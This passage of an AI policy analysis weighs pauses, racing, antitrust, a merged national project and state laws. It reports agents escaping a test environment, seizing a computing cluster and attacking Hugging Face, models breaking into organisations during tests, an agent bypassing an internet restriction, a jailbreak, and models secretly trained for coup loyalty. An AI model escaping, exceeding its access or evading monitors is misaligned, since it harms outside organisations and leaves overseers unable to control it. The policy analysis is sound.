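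A risk ceiling, or a rule that only older models may help with AI research, makes the world less safe than an unrestrained race if the first country to finish ends the danger from both countries' AI. When there is no rival, the ceiling cuts the risk from the leader's own AI from 75 per cent to 65 per cent, and the rule cuts it to 68 per cent. But both limits slow the leader most towards the end, when models are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to pull almost level with dangerous models of its own.

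This conflicts with the advice of AI Futures Project, which considers a risk ceiling the best system if a government can run it competently. The group argues that late delays are the most valuable because AI models will by then be good enough to help with safety research. It would let the government relax the ceiling if China sped up, which might avoid some of the danger Gan describes, but the government would then be loosening its limit just when models were becoming most dangerous. The group's proposal to fix the shares of computing power at 5 per cent for capability research, 25 per cent for safety and 70 per cent for customers does much better in Gan's model.

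A 12-month pause reduces the risk from 80 to 29 per cent if the leader moves its capability research to safety, but only to 71 per cent if it uses all its computing power to serve customers. Most of the benefit of a pause therefore comes from the safety work done during it.

All these percentages apply to a scenario that Gan assumed and are not forecasts. In that scenario, the leader takes 18 months at full speed to go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the best scientists, and its own AI has a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe on the way. Gan took both figures from an example by AI Futures Project, and also assumed that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader.

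The most important assumption is that the first country to finish can end the danger from both countries' AI, for instance by defending everyone against the follower's. If it can't, a 12-month pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent. If the follower also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the same pause would lower the risk to 47 per cent. A leader that pauses therefore has a good reason to share its safety research, even with a rival.

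### When to pause, and how to keep the lead

A leader that pauses too early may use up its lead before its models are dangerous. The members of AI Futures Project agree that strict pacing should begin roughly when AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether strict pacing should begin now. When Gan stretches the 18-month period to 36 months, the best time for the leader to start its pause is almost 15 months in.

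A rival could erase a lead much faster by stealing models than by doing its own research. IFP says that well-resourced states can already steal the weights of leading American models. If so, racing ahead might give China the most advanced models soon after American companies build them. AI Futures Project suggests that the United States could end up with a larger lead if its companies slowed down and improved their security first.

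In Gan's model, protecting methods and AI models also gives the leader more time. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. If the leader uses the extra time to pause for longer, the risk falls from 29 to 18 per cent, again assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip controls might, lengthens the catch-up time to 13.5 months. These results are not directly comparable because the two cuts differ in size. In the simple version of the model, a 10 per cent cut in either diffusion or the follower's own research adds about 0.6 months.

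### Have companies used their lead for safety?

In the clearest example from 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access in April to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, before other developers had anything similar. According to Anthropic, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. IFP expected Chinese organisations to have a comparable model by the end of 2026, and urged the US government to strengthen its defences before then.

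This is good evidence that a lead can reduce misuse, because defenders had time to fix software before attackers could get an equally strong model. But Anthropic gave them this time by restricting who could use the model, and did not need to slow down its research.

Companies have been less willing to commit to a pause. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic had promised to stop development if those safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

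This condition follows the same reasoning as the argument for a national lead, that there is little point in pausing if someone else immediately takes your place. But it concerns Anthropic's own lead, so Anthropic might not pause even if the United States were two years ahead of China, because another American company could be only a few weeks behind. *2028* also contains no promise that Anthropic will slow down if the United States gets the lead the company asks for.

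OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work later in 2026, after serious incidents. According to IFP, several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026).

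Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. One of its agents had bypassed a restriction on internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during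 the summer. The August pause had a fixed length, but this time OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

These episodes show that a frontier company can stop important work for weeks when it has to. The two-week pause in August used up only about 6 to 12 per cent of an American lead of four to eight months. But the companies acted because their models had already done something dangerous, not because they had time to spare. Their lead over Chinese developers may have made the decision easier, though a company whose models are attacking other organisations has strong reasons to stop them whether or not it is ahead.

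The incidents also weaken the assumption that the leading country is the more careful one. Some of the most serious known failures of control in 2026 happened at American companies, although Chinese models may refuse fewer malicious requests.

Companies can use a longer lead to make their models safer or more profitable, and they always have a financial reason to choose profit. Quartz notes that Amodei himself calls the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap". AI Futures Project therefore wants the government to set minimum shares of computing power for safety research and for customers, and to send auditors into the companies to check that they comply.

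Governments would need to act within months, which they seldom do. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If the US government waited until a dangerous model appeared to start designing limits, much of a six-month lead could pass before they took effect. IFP and AI Futures Project both recommend preparing the tests and audits in advance, although IFP would slow research only if the research crossed a defined risk threshold.

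### Does chasing a lead speed everyone up?

Trying to extend the American lead could leave less time to prepare for dangerous AI, even if the lead grows. An American company that hurries to get further ahead will reach dangerous capabilities sooner, and so will its followers, because they will learn from it. China may also respond to American efforts by investing more.

Gan's equations support part of this objection. When the leader speeds up, the gap widens, which gives the follower more to copy and speeds it up until it matches the leader's pace. In the simple version, doubling the leader's speed would eventually lengthen its lead from six months to only about 6.8 months. The catch-up time would grow more, from 12 months to about 17, so the leader could pause for longer before the follower caught up. But until the leader paused, both countries would pass through each level of capability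 twice as fast.

People who favour a lead can reply that a country can also gain one by slowing the follower down. If the leader kept its present speed and halved diffusion, the same equations would eventually give a lead of 12 months and a catch-up time of 24 months. This catch-up time is longer than the 14.9 months in Gan's own comparison because it allows the gap time to widen. Both figures assume that the follower does not respond by doing more research, so they indicate the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

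The reply is good but incomplete, because few people who want a longer American lead want only to slow China down. IFP recommends chip controls, action against distillation and better protection for model weights, none of which requires American companies to go faster. But it also recommends more electricity and easier construction of data centres, which would help them go faster. Slowing China can also provoke a reaction. Export controls, for example, probably made China's effort to develop its own chips more urgent.

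A rival's reliance on copying can also help a leader that slows down. AI Futures Project points out that if American companies paused, Chinese developers would have weaker models to distil and fewer new methods to borrow, so they would slow down too. An American pause is therefore less risky the more Chinese progress depends on American work.

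## Do American laboratories race each other any less for being in one country?

An American pause would last longest if every leading American company joined it. The national lead over China is the lead of the top American company, whose closest rival is probably also American. Suppose that rival is one month behind and the best Chinese developer is six months behind. If the leader paused alone, it could be overtaken in little more than a month, but if the American companies paused together, they would have at least six months before a Chinese developer caught up. The United States can therefore have most of the world's frontier AI and a long lead over China while none of its companies has much time to spare.

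### Several companies want the same prize

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that each company can slow its own work but not its rivals'. This helps explain why the heads of several rival companies supported slowing down in September 2026. Dario Amodei called for it, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details needed work.

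The companies also have a lot of money at stake. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these agreements last for years, so Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing. OpenAI and Anthropic filed confidentially for stock market listings that summer, at valuations of $1 trillion or more, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*.

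Sharing a country may even keep the companies closer together in the race. Researchers can move to a competitor without emigrating, and they take what they know with them. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the laboratories of gambling with people's lives, had also worked at OpenAI.

Some people think competition makes AI safer. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argues that laboratories have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers will not buy a dangerous product. The European Union's antitrust chief also thinks competition reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Zuckerberg's argument works for faults that customers notice, but it is weaker for loss of control, because most of the victims might never have bought the product.

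Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can lead a company to release a model too early in order to be first, or to hold back so that it can learn from its rivals' experiments. Releasing too early becomes more likely as the companies' technologies become more alike.

### Splitting resources among more companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

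If more companies share the same total resources, each spends a larger fraction on speed. The industry then moves faster and spends less on safety, so AGI is more likely to be catastrophic.

The model also finds that a company can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, the expected value is negative, but companies race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she works, that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

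An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Four equally matched companies race, a safe win is worth 100, and each company loses 60 in a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 70 per cent, each company's expected payoff from racing is (0.3 × ¼ × 100) − (0.7 × 60) = −34.5. If one company quits and the chance falls only to 68 per cent, its expected payoff is −0.68 × 60 = −40.8. Each company therefore does better by staying in, even though all of them would prefer that nobody raced.

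Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many companies are competing. With few competitors, extra resources can reduce the risk because companies put some of them into safety. Above the critical size, extra resources increase the risk. A plausible reason is that a company has more reason to invest in safety when it expects AGI to be worth having than when it expects AGI to be harmful. Limiting each company's computing power could therefore make a small industry less safe and a crowded one safer.

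Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a company can sometimes slow its rivals by committing to caution, if those rivals believe the commitment.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much difference a common rule would make. Its model covers the same dangerous period as Gan's work on national leads, but the competitors are three American laboratories, with no foreign rival.

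Each of the three laboratories chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. It uses 5 per cent for safety and the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three. If there is no catastrophe, one of them wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves its odds. A laboratory that arrives a year before both rivals, who are level with each other, has a 55 per cent chance of the prize, compared with 33 per cent if all three arrive together.

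Delay makes AI safer in this model because researchers have more time to learn how to control it. A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the total danger by more than a certain amount, which Gan calls its hurdle:

racing hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly cost of waiting, κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three laboratories, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 7.5 per cent and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 per cent a month.

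Under a common rule, the hurdle for a month's delay is only r, or 0.25 per cent, because the rule is based on the whole danger and all the laboratories slow down together, so none loses ground. A racing laboratory bears only part of the danger it creates and fears losing the prize, so it demands 33 times as much safety in return for the same delay.

| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Length of dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
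|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five laboratories race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three race, but arriving first wins no advantage | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

If only one of the three laboratories adopts the common rule's pace, the others cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. By Gan's formula, they would finish after about 20 months instead of 18. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent, and that fall is about 27 per cent of the improvement a common rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about one company's restraint, but in both models rivals can respond by slowing down.

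Requiring every laboratory to do more safety research would help less without a common rule on speed. If each of the three had to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety, they would all raise their capability research to 75 per cent and leave no computing power for customers. The chance of catastrophe would be 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if they used the same amount for safety under a common rule on speed.

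The 18 months and the 75 per cent are again assumptions, and Gan set κ so that the three laboratories would race at that speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, a common rule reduces it to 4 per cent, a much smaller gain. If that full-speed chance is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ makes laboratories devote half their computing power to research. In surveys of AI researchers, the median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 5 to 10 per cent, though not specifically for a race at full speed.

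The result for more laboratories also depends on the assumption that adding one does not itself add danger if they all keep the same pace. If each new laboratory does bring its own danger, each may do less research as the number grows, but the total risk still rises with every addition from one laboratory to five.

The absence of a foreign rival matters most for American policy. A common rule that added 51 months would let Chinese developers overtake American ones long before it ended. If their catch-up time is about 12 months, the last row of the table is a better guide to what a purely American rule could achieve. That row's 47 per cent is well below 75 per cent, but it excludes any danger from Chinese models.

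### When two companies can pause together

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether companies could slow down without a government forcing them. In the paper's model, two companies can change speed at any moment, and each can see the other's progress. The level of capability that people can handle safely rises steadily. Whenever the more advanced company is above that level, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

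The outcome depends on λ, a measure of how dangerous racing is. Safety advances at a fraction g of the companies' top speed. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), no permanent pause can last, because each company gains by breaking it.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, the companies may either race or keep pace with safety, and neither has a reason to change course alone.
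- If λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace with safety is stable and endless racing is not.

In one of their examples, g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and λ lies between them at 0.9. Two evenly matched companies would each earn about 0.40 if both kept pace with safety and 0.34 if both raced forever. Both prefer the first outcome, but a company that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, so they need some way to trust each other.

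The threat of restarting the race can create that trust. Each company keeps to the agreed pace as long as the other does, and returns to full speed if the other speeds up. In the main version of the strategy, the leader must give up its lead to end the race, by waiting for the follower to catch up.

Hidden capabilities make a pause harder to sustain because a company can cheat until its rival finds out. If its models stay secret for a time L, it can build a lead of L × (1 − g), where g is the rival's pace as a fraction of full speed. With L at six months and g = 0.5, the lead would be worth three months of work at full speed. If the danger is moderate, the pause collapses when detection takes too long. If the danger is high enough, the pause can survive however long detection takes, because racing is unattractive even with a head start.

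Fudenberg and Koh conclude that placing outside evaluators in the companies could help by revealing progress before a model's release. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to admit such evaluators. To help in this way, the evaluators would have to tell competitors something about each company's progress as well as report on its safety.

### A shared country matters only through its government

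| | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Gan | Fudenberg and Koh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors | Varying number | Usually three | Two |
| What each chooses | How to split resources between speed and safety | Share of computing power for capability research | Its speed at every moment |
| Source of safety | Each company's spending | Time and a fixed amount of research | Outside progress at a steady rate |
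| Can they respond to each other later? | No | No | Yes |
| What slows the race | Fewer companies or believable commitments | A common rule, or publishing everything at once | The threat of renewed racing |

The models differ most on voluntary restraint. In Gan's model, laboratories choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot punish a rival that breaks a promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model they can, which is more realistic, but there are only two companies. American companies would have to watch several competitors, and each would have to decide whether cheating by one justified everyone racing again. A lasting voluntary pause is therefore possible in theory, but harder for the American industry than for two companies.

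Being in the same country does not by itself make companies race less in any of these models. They race less if something limits them all, or if they can agree on a pace and check that the others are keeping to it. The US government can limit all American companies, let them coordinate, or require them to admit inspectors. Without such action, concentrating development in the United States does little to change their incentives.

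Publishing findings could also end the race in Gan's model. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace a common rule would set. But Chinese developers would read the findings too. Secrecy protects the American lead over China but also gives American companies a reason to race each other. Sharing findings only among American laboratories could end the race and still protect the lead, but thousands of people would have to keep the findings secret.

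### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

American companies that agreed to slow down could break antitrust law, which forbids competitors from unreasonably restraining trade. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reported that laboratories already feared working together on safety would attract investigations. Anthropic had asked regulators for guidance on what the law allowed.

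The main law is the Sherman Act. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. If a court decided that a pacing agreement was simply a restriction on output, it would probably rule the agreement illegal, however good the safety argument for it.

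According to Holland & Knight, a court would look much more favorably on a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. But that promise would also leave each company free to race. The agreements that would slow the industry most, such as limits on computing power for training or on using AI to improve AI, are the riskiest legally. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination need government support.

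Specialists disagree about how courts would rule. Clubic quotes David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe eventually increases output and so helps competition. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the companies have hurt their case by talking about slowing down, when they could have agreed on safety procedures and let any delay follow from those.

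A European case shows how cooperation on safety could go wrong. Carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI companies that agree on minimum safety standards could similarly agree not to exceed them.

The companies have not all asked for the same antitrust exemption. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Amodei wrote of a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, as the three companies had already been doing for several weeks. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad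 exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

US officials responded coolly. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption. He thinks they want barriers against new competitors. David Sacks called the request a pretext for a cartel. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules behind a waiver.

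Their suspicion is reasonable, but it conflicts with two of the models. Ferguson fears rules that keep new companies out, whereas Gan's results and those of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that fewer competitors would make the race safer. A government could accept some loss of competition for that reason, but it would need to make sure the remaining companies slowed down, because they could keep racing each other even when protected from new competitors.

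Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former officials generally think existing law is enough. Stanley Woodward, who then ran the antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern and pointed to a 2014 policy under which companies can share technical information about cyber threats. AI companies could probably share incident reports, defensive methods and information about attacks on their models in the same way. The policy does not settle whether they could agree on release dates or the speed of development.

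Companies have lacked even general guidance since December 2024, when the Biden administration withdrew the federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* notes that the antitrust agencies asked for views on new guidelines in February 2026 but had not issued any by the time of writing. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection.

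Guidance would not remove the risk entirely, because private companies and individuals can sue too. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow progress. An exemption passed by Congress would protect the companies better than an official's assurance. Congress could also set the limit by law, so that companies would not need to agree on one themselves.

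### Merging the companies into one project

A more drastic answer to racing is a single national project. The government would bring the leading companies' researchers, chips and models together under one management, or take control of them itself. The attraction is that, in Gan's formula, having only one laboratory (N = 1) removes the part of the hurdle that comes from competing for the prize, so the laboratory chooses the same slow pace as it would under a common rule.

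Dziuda favours a milder version of this idea, which combines limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain, so that they have room for both safety and new capabilities. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation improves welfare in some circumstances but not all.

A single project could also be easier to protect from spies. Guards would have fewer buildings to watch, fewer people would need access to the models' weights, and the government could apply military-style security. If these measures reduced the spread of methods to China, the United States could pause for longer before China caught up. But a thief who got in could take the whole American industry's best work at once.

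The gain from less racing would also be smaller than the formula implies, because China would still be a competitor. If we treat a Chinese project as the second of two equal laboratories, Gan's figure for the chance of catastrophe rises from 6 to 53 per cent. The comparison is rough because China is behind. But a government that created a national project to beat China would be unlikely to run it at a fraction of 1 per cent of its computing power.

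#### Who would control it?

The people in charge of a single national project would control the country's most capable AI, with no American rival. At present, customers can change supplier, and researchers who distrust their employer can join a competitor. Under a national project, researchers who objected to a decision would have no other American frontier laboratory to join.

The worst possibility is that a small group uses the project to seize the government. People attempting a coup have needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and could be stopped if enough of them refused. Advanced AI could do much of that work, including surveillance, planning, propaganda and cyberattacks, so a leader with sole control of it would need far fewer willing people. Someone inside the project might also train its models to be secretly loyal to him before the army and government departments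 adopted them. If there were several independent laboratories, another one might detect the secret loyalty or supply systems that could resist those models.

No current AI could run a country, but the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents gives some idea of how much AI agents can do together. According to Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped and exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and hundreds of them joined the attack. A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly said that no person directed the individual steps. The attack is evidence about large cyber operations, but only indirect evidence about coups.

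A chief executive could also try to misuse a company's models, and a public project would answer to Congress and the courts in ways that a company does not. Having several laboratories gives an ambitious person more places to try, but someone who succeeded at a single public project would gain much more power. The second danger seems worse, because after an attempt at one of several companies, the others could still respond.

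Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that meaningful control needs someone outside an organisation who can check its decisions and respond effectively. They note that different groups currently hold the power to build AI, to check it and to stop it. A national project could give all three powers to one government. Congress could create an independent inspector with the power to halt the project, but the inspector would have to defy the government that wanted the project to win.

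#### One project, one set of mistakes

Laboratories can help each other discover mistakes. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised network traffic in May but did not understand its importance until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed what had happened, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three break-ins by its own models, a count it later raised to four. A single project with one set of methods might have missed the warning or kept it secret.

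But every additional laboratory is another place where a serious accident can happen. Having more laboratories therefore protects better against mistakes that someone can notice and correct than against a failure that becomes a catastrophe before anyone else learns of it.

A merger could also alarm China. Chinese leaders might see a government-run AI programme as a military one, and respond by merging their own companies or taking greater risks. Tighter security would also make the American project harder to observe. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. If they do, this secrecy would make it harder for the two countries to sustain a pause.

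#### Less drastic alternatives

A common rule could reduce racing as much as a merger would, while leaving several companies to check one another. A merger's main added advantage would be security, and the government could get part of that by requiring every frontier company to protect its models to the same standard. The case for merging would be stronger if companies kept evading a common rule, or if the government could secure only one site. Even then, the government would need outside inspectors in place before it gave the merged project control of the most capable models, because the project's leaders might be able to refuse inspection afterwards.

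A government could also start its own cautious project and leave the private companies independent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this can make the race safer, even though it adds a competitor, because a public project that puts safety before speed encourages the others to be more careful. The Harris School of Public Policy says Switzerland is pursuing a similar model. But a Swiss or American public laboratory would need enough chips and skilled researchers to compete seriously, or the companies would have little reason to change their behaviour.

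## Does having one government in charge make safety rules easier to pass and enforce?

A government can regulate companies in its own territory without another government's agreement. The United States could therefore impose a common rule on most frontier developers faster than a group of countries could by treaty. So far, however, the federal government has mostly asked companies to make voluntary commitments, and the binding American rules come from the states.

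### What a host government can do

The leading American developers have their headquarters and much of their computing power in the United States. This gives the US government jurisdiction, or legal authority, over the companies and that computing power, so Congress could give federal officials every power in this table.

| Power | What it could do for safety | Federal position in December 2026 |
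|---|---|---|
| Compel information | Reveal accidents and unreleased models | No general duty to report AI accidents |
| Inspect | Test models and check security on site | Officials test models that companies volunteer |
| License | Make training or release depend on permission | No general licence |
| Fine | Make it expensive to break a rule | No fines specific to frontier AI |
| Stop a training run | Halt work on a dangerous model | No law written for this purpose |
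| Control chips and data centres | Cap the computing power a developer uses | Export controls, but no cap on training at home |

Older laws fill some of the gaps. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices and will probably compel executives to testify and hand over documents. But consumer protection law deals mainly with how a company treats its customers, so it is less useful against a model that nobody outside the company has used.

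Authority over data centres is especially useful because a large training run needs thousands of linked chips and a lot of electricity, which makes it hard to hide or move. American officials could send inspectors to a site in Texas or order its operator to switch off the machines. A foreign government would need American permission to do either.

A treaty takes longer than a national law because negotiators have to agree on a text, each country has to ratify it and pass its own laws, and inspectors need access to sites abroad. Countries began signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and thirty years later it is still not in force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so.

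A national law can take years to put into practice. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring companies to report serious cyber incidents, but four years later officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, expects similar trouble with AI because there is no agreed way to measure loss of control.

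### How the government blocked two models in a day

The US government can act within hours when it uses a power it already has. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply.

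The government relied on export controls, which it had previously used mainly for chips and chipmaking tools. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, report that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic pledged to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved.

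This is good evidence that one government can quickly change what its frontier developers do, but weaker evidence that it can do so well. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards, and said it had received only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", as LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports. Lawyers also questioned whether export controls can regulate access to a model.

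Two days before the order, Anthropic had asked for a federal power to block dangerous models. It objected to this order because it thought the process was neither fair nor based on facts. The company was also in a dispute with the Pentagon. It had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had then moved to blacklist it as a supplier. Nothing shows that the dispute caused the order, but a company in that position can't easily tell whether a decision was made for safety or political reasons.

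The order could also have disrupted research, because many people at American laboratories are foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls based on their users' nationality. A laboratory that applied such controls to its staff could shut some of its safety researchers out of the models they study.

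### Voluntary tests and a one-page Accord

In June 2026, President Trump also ordered officials to set up voluntary testing of frontier models before release. The White House presented the result to leading AI companies on 4 August but did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together the main terms from people familiar with it:

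- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but defines neither of those terms.
- A developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release.
- Companies should submit models that are almost ready to launch.
- Open-weight models appear to be outside the scheme.

Tests just before launch come too late to catch some dangers. An unreleased OpenAI model carried out part of the July attack on Hugging Face, and a test of nearly finished products might never have covered that model. Nolan reports that the scheme may limit employees' access to a model during the review, but this would not help with an accident during training.

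Companies that publish their models' weights were unsure whether they could submit those models. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. His criticism is reasonable even though the scheme is voluntary, because companies can hardly predict how officials will apply secret thresholds.

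On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for attempts to get into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
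3. An outside auditor or evaluator tests the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board reads the auditors' reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The Accord covers training, which makes it broader than the testing scheme. But it has no penalties and names no agency to supervise the companies. Each company can choose and pay its own auditor, and the audit reports can stay secret. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", which means a company could abandon it without breaking any law.

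CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have their board committees meet by the same date. If they keep to these dates, outsiders will be checking the controls of the main American laboratories four months after the signing, which is much faster than Congress usually works. However, the deadline for hiring an auditor does little to establish what the auditor will be allowed to see.

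The Accord suggests that it may later make sense to turn these steps into law. The administration has so far rejected sweeping legislation. It has set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which will consider how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the group must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, about the start of February 2027.

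### Binding rules in three states

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so a single state legislature has authority over most American frontier AI developers. California acted first with SB 53, which came into force in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

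| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Scope | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers above the same two thresholds |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model |
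| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois passed a third law, SB 315, in 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says SB 315 shares requirements with the other two laws, and recommends all three as the basis for a federal law. Anthropic also supported all three.

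The California and New York laws mainly give officials and the public more information. They do not let either state block a release or stop a training run, and the fines are small relative to developers' revenue. One violation would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue at most 0.2 per cent of it, and larger developers would lose a much smaller share. Bad publicity or a lawsuit may worry developers more than the fines.

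The definitions leave gaps too. In California, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Another category covers models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company might therefore not have to report that an agent broke into another organisation's computers if nobody was hurt.

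### Should a federal law replace the state laws?

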